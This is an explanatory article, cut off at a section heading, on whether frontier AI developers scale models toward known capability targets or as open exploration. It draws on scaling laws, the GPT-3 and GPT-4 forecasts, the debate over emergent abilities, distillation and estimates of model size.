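# Whether frontier AI models are scaled toward known capability targets or as open exploration

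## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of these models. Much of the models' progress has come from scale, meaning bigger models, more training text and more computing power. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts rough estimates of the cost of the most expensive single training run to date, which rise from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. The latest figure is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

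The training run that produces the finished model is only part of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs behind released models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Developers therefore spend billions on the way to a new model, though by public estimates no single run has yet cost that much.

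In the first and most general stage of training, developers train a model to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or part of one. That objective does not mention writing software, proving theorems or persuading voters, so a company can pay for an enormous training run without specifying anything the model should be able to do. The company may still have a target written down elsewhere. It may build large models to find out what is possible, and small ones once it knows what it needs. Or rivalry and money may explain the growth in model size, whatever the developer knows. The answer matters in practice because safety staff can prepare tests for a dangerous ability more easily if they know it is coming. And if large models are mostly a stage on the way to small ones, whatever the large ones can do will soon be cheap.

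### From text to a working model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

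The measure of success is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token, given the tokens before it. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 as the opening word, then "really" 0.02, "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.01. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average, the loss, is about 3.11. If a better model raises "chocolate" to 0.04 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to about 2.76. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which drops here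 from about 22 to about 16. Loosely, the first model was as unsure as someone choosing among 22 equally likely words.

This average doesn't show where an improvement came from. A model can lower its loss by the same amount by picking up common turns of phrase or by getting better at the last line of a calculation. So a developer may forecast the loss of its next model quite well and still not know what the model will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written on the dangers of AI, as claiming that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky offered no survey of past forecasts, so the remark is better taken as a challenge to produce one than as a finding. Mowshowitz warns that the measure misses everything that happens after pretraining, which is at least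 half the picture. He also warns that its value depends on the training data and on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so figures from different families of models can't be compared directly.

After pretraining, developers train the model further for particular uses. Much of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. The developer has to choose the tasks, and a company that rewards a model for solving mathematics problems is clearly targeting a particular ability. The puzzle about next-token prediction therefore applies much more to pretraining than to this second stage.

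How far that choice determines the outcome is a separate question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques aimed at specific capabilities are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge corpus. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. If this is right, a developer can aim the later stages at a target, but the base model, which was trained only to predict text, limits how far those stages can get.

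After training, the developer runs the model to serve users or do work. This is called inference, and it costs the developer money for every token the model reads or writes.

### What "larger" means

People use the word "scale" for three different quantities. Total parameters are all the adjustable numbers in the model. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. In many recent designs they are a small fraction of the total, because the model consists of many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion per token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

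A simple rule connects the last two. For pretraining,

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model computes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the procedure works out how to adjust it. Inference needs only the first two, so running a model costs about $2N$ operations per token.

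The three quantities can rank the same models differently. For a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes $7.8 \times 10^{23}$. The second model needs more computation to train but only about an eighth as much to process each token. It is the smaller model for a company that has to serve it to millions of people, but the larger one for a regulator who counts training compute. Since the leading companies rarely publish any of these numbers for their best models, outsiders often have only the price to go on, and a price can fall because of better chips or thinner margins while the model stays the same size.

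Distillation is one way to make a small model. It involves training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than the right answer alone. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* gives the example of a teacher that assigns an image a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat and 0.5% a car. From these probabilities, the student also learns that dogs look more like cats than like cars. A student language model can instead train on the teacher's written answers, which requires no access to the teacher's inner workings.

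### Three accounts of why developers scale

On the first account, developers choose a capability target, meaning an ability that the model should have, and build whatever they expect to achieve it. OpenAI's statements give this some support, because they rank the abilities the company wants. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals. He adds that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but gives this a lower priority, because automated research on AI and its safety seems more urgent. Still, a goal for several years of work is much looser than a specification for one training run, and a developer could sincerely hold such a goal while having very little idea what the next model will do.

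On the second view, the exploration-and-compression account, developers build large models because they don't know which abilities will appear, then get the abilities they need from a smaller model once they know which ones those are. Pachocki supports the first half in the same essay, writing that AI is "grown more than designed" and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. But either half could be true without the other, since a developer might never manage to shrink a model that surprised it, or might shrink one whose abilities it expected.

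The word "exploration" is also ambiguous. Denain and Wu call the final training run the last step in a long "process of exploration", by which they mean experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that never reach the public. This is a search for a good training method, and it is equally consistent with having a firm capability target or not having one. A search for unknown abilities is different and would begin in earnest at about the point where the search for a method ends, once a large model is finished and people can try things on it.

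The idea of training a large model first and a small one afterwards is older than today's language models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) compared training and deployment to the life stages of an insect, whose larval body is suited to extracting energy and nutrients from its surroundings and whose completely different adult body is suited to travelling and reproducing. They objected that machine learning used much the same model for both stages, although training can take huge amounts of computation and needn't run in real time, while a service with many users has to respond quickly and use little computation. They argued that developers should be willing to train a very cumbersome model if that makes it easier to extract structure from the data, and then transfer what it has learned to a small one.

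Hinton and colleagues compressed networks without exploring for new abilities. They chose their tasks, recognising handwritten digits, speech and images, before training anything. Their small digit network made 74 errors with distillation and 146 without it, compared with the large network's 67, but it could not have shown a new ability because it could only choose among ten digits. The work supplies the compression half of the second account, and its reason for compressing, cheaper deployment, is unrelated to finding out what is possible.

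Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came closer to the present question in July 2024 when he claimed that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He argued that current models are so large because training on next-token prediction makes them memorise the internet, including the strings that a standard cryptographic function produces from common numbers. Most of this is waste if the goal is a model that can think, but the training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts, and there is too much text to separate them by hand. In his view, a large model can help to rewrite the text into cleaner, synthetic material. The next model trains on that material and helps to prepare better material for its successor, and so on until the training set is so good that even a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, would be strong by the standards of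 2024. Such a model might do slightly worse on exams that test recall, because it would not have memorised every fact in subjects such as chemistry.

In Karpathy's account, the large model rewrites training text for a smaller one. The developer already knows it wants a model that can reason without storing so many facts, and it doesn't need to discover anything unexpected along the way. But exploration would also produce a large model first and a small one of similar ability some months later, so the order of release can't show which happened. It would count for Karpathy's mechanism if the small model had trained on text rewritten by a larger one and were weaker on facts than on reasoning. It would count for exploration if the developer had found an ability it did not expect and only then tried to reproduce it in a smaller model. Neither may apply, because a developer could have found a better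 training method and built the small model without a large one's help. Karpathy's "have to" is a strong claim, and one good case of that kind would refute it.

On the third account, developers scale because rivals do, because investors will pay for it, and because customers want more than existing models and chips can supply, regardless of what developers know about the abilities that will result. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing amid intense competition, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A company in that position might train a larger model without aiming for a particular ability or being very curious about what the model will be able to do.

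Pressure of this kind can also produce targets. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on the same goal for a similar reason, that it is the only way to stay at the frontier. So the accounts are not strict alternatives, and evidence for one is often not evidence against another.

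### Four questions for each case

The record of particular models can at least partly distinguish scaling toward known capability targets from open exploration. Six cases, from GPT-3 in 2020 to the models of late 2026, are documented well enough to be worth checking, using the same questions for each.

1. What did the developer state before the run? Only a dated statement from before the results counts for much, since anyone can call an ability a target once the model has it. Companies also keep most of their plans private, so silence is weak evidence that they had no target.
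2. What did anyone predict? A forecast of the loss, a forecast of a score on a given test and a forecast that the model will be able to do some new kind of work are three very different achievements, and success at the first doesn't imply success at the others.
3. What turned up? The interesting abilities are those that the developer itself did not expect. An ability that merely surprised the public may have been in the plan all along.
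4. What did a smaller or cheaper model later achieve, and how soon? The answer has to specify smaller in which sense (total parameters, active parameters, training compute or only price), on which tasks the two models matched, and whether the larger one had any part in making the smaller.

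## GPT-3 and GPT-4: predictable loss, unpredicted abilities

Although GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are old by the standards of late 2026, they are the natural first cases because OpenAI published a fair amount about what it expected from each and, for GPT-4, how it made its forecasts.

### The scaling laws

Four months before GPT-3 appeared, researchers at OpenAI published a way to forecast a model's loss before training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along power laws, which means that multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same corresponding factor. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law, and the group found one for each of three resources:

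$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L(D) \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L(C) \propto C^{-0.050},$$

with $N$, $D$ and $C$ standing for parameters, training tokens and training compute as before. The first two hold when the other resources are plentiful. The third assumes that the developer divides the compute between a bigger model and more text in the best possible way.

These exponents are small. With ten times the compute, the loss falls by about 11%, since $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$. The loss of the invented model in the chocolate example would drop from 3.11 to about 2.77, roughly the same improvement as it got from raising the probability of one word from 1% to 4%. Halving the loss would take $2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute.

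Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws hold. They knew that the trends must eventually level off, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Their own formulas began to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, though they thought that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems. Still, a developer who stays close to the fitted range can predict fairly well how much a bigger run will improve the model, as long as improvement is measured in loss.

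Kaplan and colleagues also used the formulas to recommend that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later revised this split in favour of more text. So a developer in 2020 had a reason to build a very large model even without a particular ability in mind, because this was the most compute-efficient known way to lower the loss.

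Kaplan and colleagues thought that a lower loss might bring new abilities, which their curves would not predict. They wrote that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", and compared loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't show the particular technologies behind it.

### What OpenAI was testing with GPT-3

In 2020, getting a language model to do a task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to avoid this extra training. People can often pick up a language task from one instruction or a couple of examples, and GPT-2 had shown faint signs of a similar ability, which the group called in-context learning. When its prompt, the text a user gives the model, contained a few solved examples, GPT-2 sometimes continued the pattern correctly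 with no change to its parameters. It was bad at this, scoring only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. But loss was improving smoothly with scale, and in-context learning depends on the many skills a model has absorbed into its parameters, so the group thought it plausible that this ability would improve strongly too. They trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis.

The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. It trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the $6ND$ rule comes to about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens. Training several sizes makes sense for an experiment, because a trend can't be measured from one model. OpenAI then tested every model with no examples in the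 prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

Brown and colleagues tested the scaling law for loss across another two orders of magnitude of compute and found at most a slight departure from the predicted trend. The results also supported the hypothesis about in-context learning. Across 42 benchmarks, scores with several examples in the prompt rose faster with model size than scores with none. On Natural Questions, the largest model scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with several. Scores on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size.

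Arithmetic was a striking exception. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and every harder kind of sum less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, 94.2% on three-digit subtraction and about 25% on four-digit problems. Memorisation can't explain much of this, because when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and 2,000 of their subtractions, they found only 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. The model also made human-looking mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

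Something similar happened on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with questions chosen to fool language models. The smaller versions all scored no better than chance, and the largest did noticeably better on only one of the three rounds. On some other tasks, scale didn't help at all. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and no version could spell a word backwards.

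GPT-3 was a much more directed project than blind search. OpenAI had a particular general ability in mind, learning from examples in the prompt, and had a reason to expect more of it from a larger model. But it set no score that GPT-3 had to reach, and it published no forecast for arithmetic or any other single task. Brown and colleagues wrote the ten arithmetic tests themselves, so somebody had wondered whether the model could add, but that does not show that anyone expected the jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

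OpenAI published the hypothesis with the results rather than before the run, though the seven smaller models and the failures it reported suggest that it was a real test. Kaplan and colleagues published before GPT-3 appeared, but they forecast the loss rather than abilities.

### Who foresaw what

On 28 May 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that simple neural networks would keep getting more intelligent as they grew. Branwen (2020) wrote that the benefits of scale had continued just as OpenAI forecast, although Branwen had expected them to be fading by about 100 billion parameters. Yet the essay also lists GPT-3's "unpredicted meta-learning" as evidence that AI researchers have no coherent model of how progress happens. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is another name for the ability that Brown and colleagues say they built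 GPT-3 to test.

The two claims can be reconciled. OpenAI expected the ability to grow, while most of the field, which had mostly not taken scaling seriously, did not. OpenAI also had not designed the training procedure to produce the ability, since GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token. Branwen's better argument is that GPT-3's scores on the usual benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect its jokes or its mostly working programming tutorials. The in-context learning results might have, but only for a reader who already thought that ability important. If so, OpenAI could have confirmed its hypothesis and still not have known much about what the model could do. Branwen asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?" but did not have an answer.

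The essay offers a guess at why an ability might arrive suddenly. A network can lower its loss on sums by memorising common ones. But the training text contains more sums than it can store, so at some point a network that adds predicts the text better than one that recalls answers, and training shifts towards addition. This fits the arithmetic results, although Branwen had no measurements of GPT-3's internals to support it.

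After GPT-3, a sceptic drew the opposite conclusion from the same curves. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts that loss will keep falling but predicts that bigger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Later models have refuted this prediction, but it was reasonable at the time because nothing in the scaling laws contradicted it. Branwen and the sceptic could agree on the loss of a model a hundred times larger and still disagree completely about what it would be able to do.

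Branwen also wrote in the essay that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before", which is close to the exploration-and-compression account. Branwen was arguing against researchers who wanted the field to concentrate on small, cheap models. The argument then rested on general experience, because nobody had yet shrunk GPT-3.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI had become much more secretive and much better at forecasting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its stated goal, to better understand and generate text in complex and nuanced situations, is too vague to count as a capability target, but its forecasts are much more precise.

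One forecast was of the final loss. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c.$$

Here $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and $c$ is a floor on the loss, set by the part of the text that no model could predict. The simple law of Kaplan and colleagues has no such floor. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

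OpenAI also tried to forecast something nearer to an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model has to write a short Python function that works, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate falls with compute along a power law,

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

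where the average runs over a set $P$ of problems. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered a forecast for each before training ended, relying only on information from before training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, and the main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI had expected.

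This was a real advance on GPT-3, but the method could not cover every problem. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore measured how much GPT-4 would improve on problems that far smaller models could already occasionally solve. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, where an entirely new ability was most likely to appear.

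OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even when the result went against them. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, which extrapolating from those models would not have predicted.

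OpenAI published no forecast of the exam results that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for any of the exams. But the gains varied widely between exams. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, lower than GPT-3.5's 36. Neither model scored above 2 out of 5 on an advanced high-school English exam.

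The report contains one clear sign that OpenAI was targeting a particular ability. GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, although the rest of the pretraining was general. GPT-4 scored 92% on the benchmark, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5.

The GPT-4 report presents its forecasts as a test of OpenAI's training methods, not as a way to choose a model size that would reach some pass rate on HumanEval. A company can't tune a run that large by trial and error, so it needs methods that behave the same way at every scale, and a correct forecast is evidence that it has them. Forecasting a broad set of abilities in advance was still a plan in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that it hoped to register such forecasts before future large runs began.

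### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Between the two models, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic generalized this pattern. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), they argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. They considered the two compatible because each task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, they cited DeepMind's Gopher, which improved just as abruptly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

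Ganguli and colleagues thought that predictable gains in overall performance were driving investment. If a company can calculate that more compute will make its model better across the board, spending the money is less risky, even if nobody can list the specific improvements in advance. This supports the view that investment drives the growth in model size.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that the later dispute is about. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it.

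The most instructive example is Word in Context, a test on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, had seen no improvement as their models grew. They suspected that the design was to blame and suggested an architecture that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change. It was a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind as GPT-3, trained with about eight times as much compute.

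Wei and colleagues thought that better data or training could lower the model size at which an ability appears. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to score well above chance on MMLU, while Chinchilla did so with 70 billion and a similar amount of compute. If emergence is real in this sense, a developer has to build the large model to find out what it can do, but may well be able to get the same ability from a smaller one later. That would fit the exploration-and-compression account very well.

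In 2023 three researchers at Stanford replied that the jumps were mostly an effect of how people had scored the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, started from the fact that many benchmarks give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose that an answer is $L$ tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

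$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

For an answer of ten tokens, five invented models of increasing size might look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the one before it, so the middle column falls in a straight line. The last column stays near zero for three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, and a researcher would conclude that they can't do the task at all.

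Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the option the model rates most likely is correct and nothing otherwise. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

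Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was improving while the score was still flat. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answers to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues fairly reply that multiple-choice scores can also change abruptly, because a model gets credit only when the correct option is its top choice. The jumps disappeared when they rescored some of these tasks for LaMDA, a family of Google models, using the probability the model gave each option.

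The mirage argument seems right about most of the famous examples, including arithmetic. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." But the argument is less reassuring about prediction. People who want a sum need every digit to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and it is very sensitive to small errors in a forecast. If a forecaster expects each token to be right 90% of the time and the true figure is 95%, the share of correct ten-token answers will be 60% instead of the predicted 35%. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some later work does find abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes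 several such measures jumping at the same moment in small models, though they track things like word length and vocabulary rather than abilities a developer would pay for.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

For several years abilities were hard to forecast, though forecasting should be easy if the underlying abilities improve smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied why this was so on multiple-choice tests, using five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. They followed individual questions through each step of the scoring. The scoring starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. It then compares this with the probabilities of the wrong options, and marks the question right if the correct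 option has the highest probability.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how the probability of the correct option compares with those of the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, and so gets the mark. A larger model gives the correct option 4% but a wrong one 5%, and so loses the mark, although it gives the right answer twice the probability. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which the usual scaling laws don't cover. For about 90% of a set of school science questions, compute correlated strongly with the probability of the right answer. Once the wrong options entered the calculation, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring by probability instead of all or nothing, which had worked well against sudden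 jumps, did little to fix this.

A more optimistic result came from Apple in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and fitted benchmark accuracy $Q$ directly to training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are different for each benchmark and, for multiple-choice tests, $Q$ is adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. This is nearly the curve that OpenAI had used for HumanEval. The group trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the cheaper runs and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The worst, for grade-school mathematics,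 was off by about 5.6.

The two papers are compatible because Schaeffer and colleagues tracked single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues tracked whole benchmarks, in which the ups and downs of single questions largely cancel out. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because weaker results were too noisy. Like OpenAI with HumanEval, they could forecast an ability only once it had begun to show. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI had covered on its chosen programming problems.

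### What forecasting does for a target

A reliable curve of this kind would let a developer put a price on a target. Turned around, the formula gives the compute needed for a chosen score:

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{-\log Q}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose a model gets 50% on some benchmark and small runs suggest that $\alpha$ is 0.2, again an invented figure. Reaching 80% would then take about 290 times the compute, and reaching 90% about 12,000 times. A company could then decide whether the ability was worth the money or whether to look for a better training method. Ganguli and colleagues expected some developers to aim at a specific ability that has its own scaling law, while others tried to improve their models in general. The claim that developers must build large models without knowing what they will be able to do becomes weaker as developers learn to forecast more abilities.

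But even perfect forecasts for every existing benchmark would miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, a task they believed language models should never be used for. Nobody had trained Anthropic's models to do it. When the researchers described real defendants in the prompt, accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, got 66% on the same data. The model's errors were somewhat less skewed against Black defendants than those of COMPAS, or even more skewed, depending on whether the prompt mentioned race. The model would have had this ability and bias even if nobody had tested for them.

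In this case, though, accuracy had been rising across the smaller models too. Anyone who had written the prompt earlier could have predicted the ability without training the largest model. Much of what surprises people about a new model may be like this, and a developer could look for it at little expense by trying more things on the models it already has. In-context learning was barely visible in GPT-2, but people who thought it mattered could see it. The case for building a large model to explore is strongest for abilities that smaller models show no sign of even when tested, as with GPT-3 and Word in Context. To find out about those abilities, a developer has little choice but to train the bigger model or find a better way of training the small one.

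## GPT-4o and the smaller leading models of 2023 and 2024

Until 2023, each generation of leading language models was far larger than the one before. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 probably had about 1.8 trillion, although OpenAI has never published the number. Leading models then became smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had only about 200 billion parameters, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, a leading model would have had close to 10 trillion by then.

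The exploration-and-compression account predicts this pattern, but a company would probably also have made its models smaller simply because it had gained many users.

### Estimating the size of a secret model

The firmest evidence comes from models with published sizes. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. Erdil had to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their speed and price.

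To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case, a single chip running a model that uses all $N$ of its parameters for every token. The time per token is then

$$T = \max\left(\frac{pN}{M},\ \frac{2Nu}{F}\right),$$

where $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $M$ the number of bytes the chip can read per second, $u$ the number of users it serves at once and $F$ the number of operations it can do per second. Both terms are proportional to $N$, so on this one chip a model an eighth of the size is eight times faster. A provider can speed up a large model by splitting it across many chips, but the chips then spend more of their time waiting for one another. In a simplified version of Erdil's equations, the highest possible speed depends only on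 roughly the cube root of the model's size, so shrinking a model eightfold about doubles it. Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to size, and Erdil combined it with price.

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while that version of GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could serve scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a company with a very good set-up might have broken even serving GPT-4 itself, so the lower guess of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on the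 assumption that Anthropic was making a healthy profit.

Erdil thought that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, suggests how much the method depends on knowing the chips and the model's design. It costs $15 per million output tokens, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives its speed as 62 tokens per second. Both figures are almost identical to those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The article estimated that 50 billion of them were active for each token, less than half the number Moonshot AI later published.

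*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how many isolated facts it knows. A model can't work out such a fact, for example the year an obscure museum was founded, so it has to store it in its parameters. Li put about 1,300 of these questions to 93 open models of known size and found that ten times the parameters add about 16 percentage points to the score. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which on Li's curve correspond to roughly 600 billion and 400 billion parameters. A ninefold reduction should have lowered the score by about 15 points rather than 3. Li's estimates can be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so Erdil's figures for both models are just within the margin of error. The leading models very probably stopped growing and got smaller, but "tenfold" is a rough guess, and Erdil's own numbers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a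 reduction of only four or five times.

### The Chinchilla law

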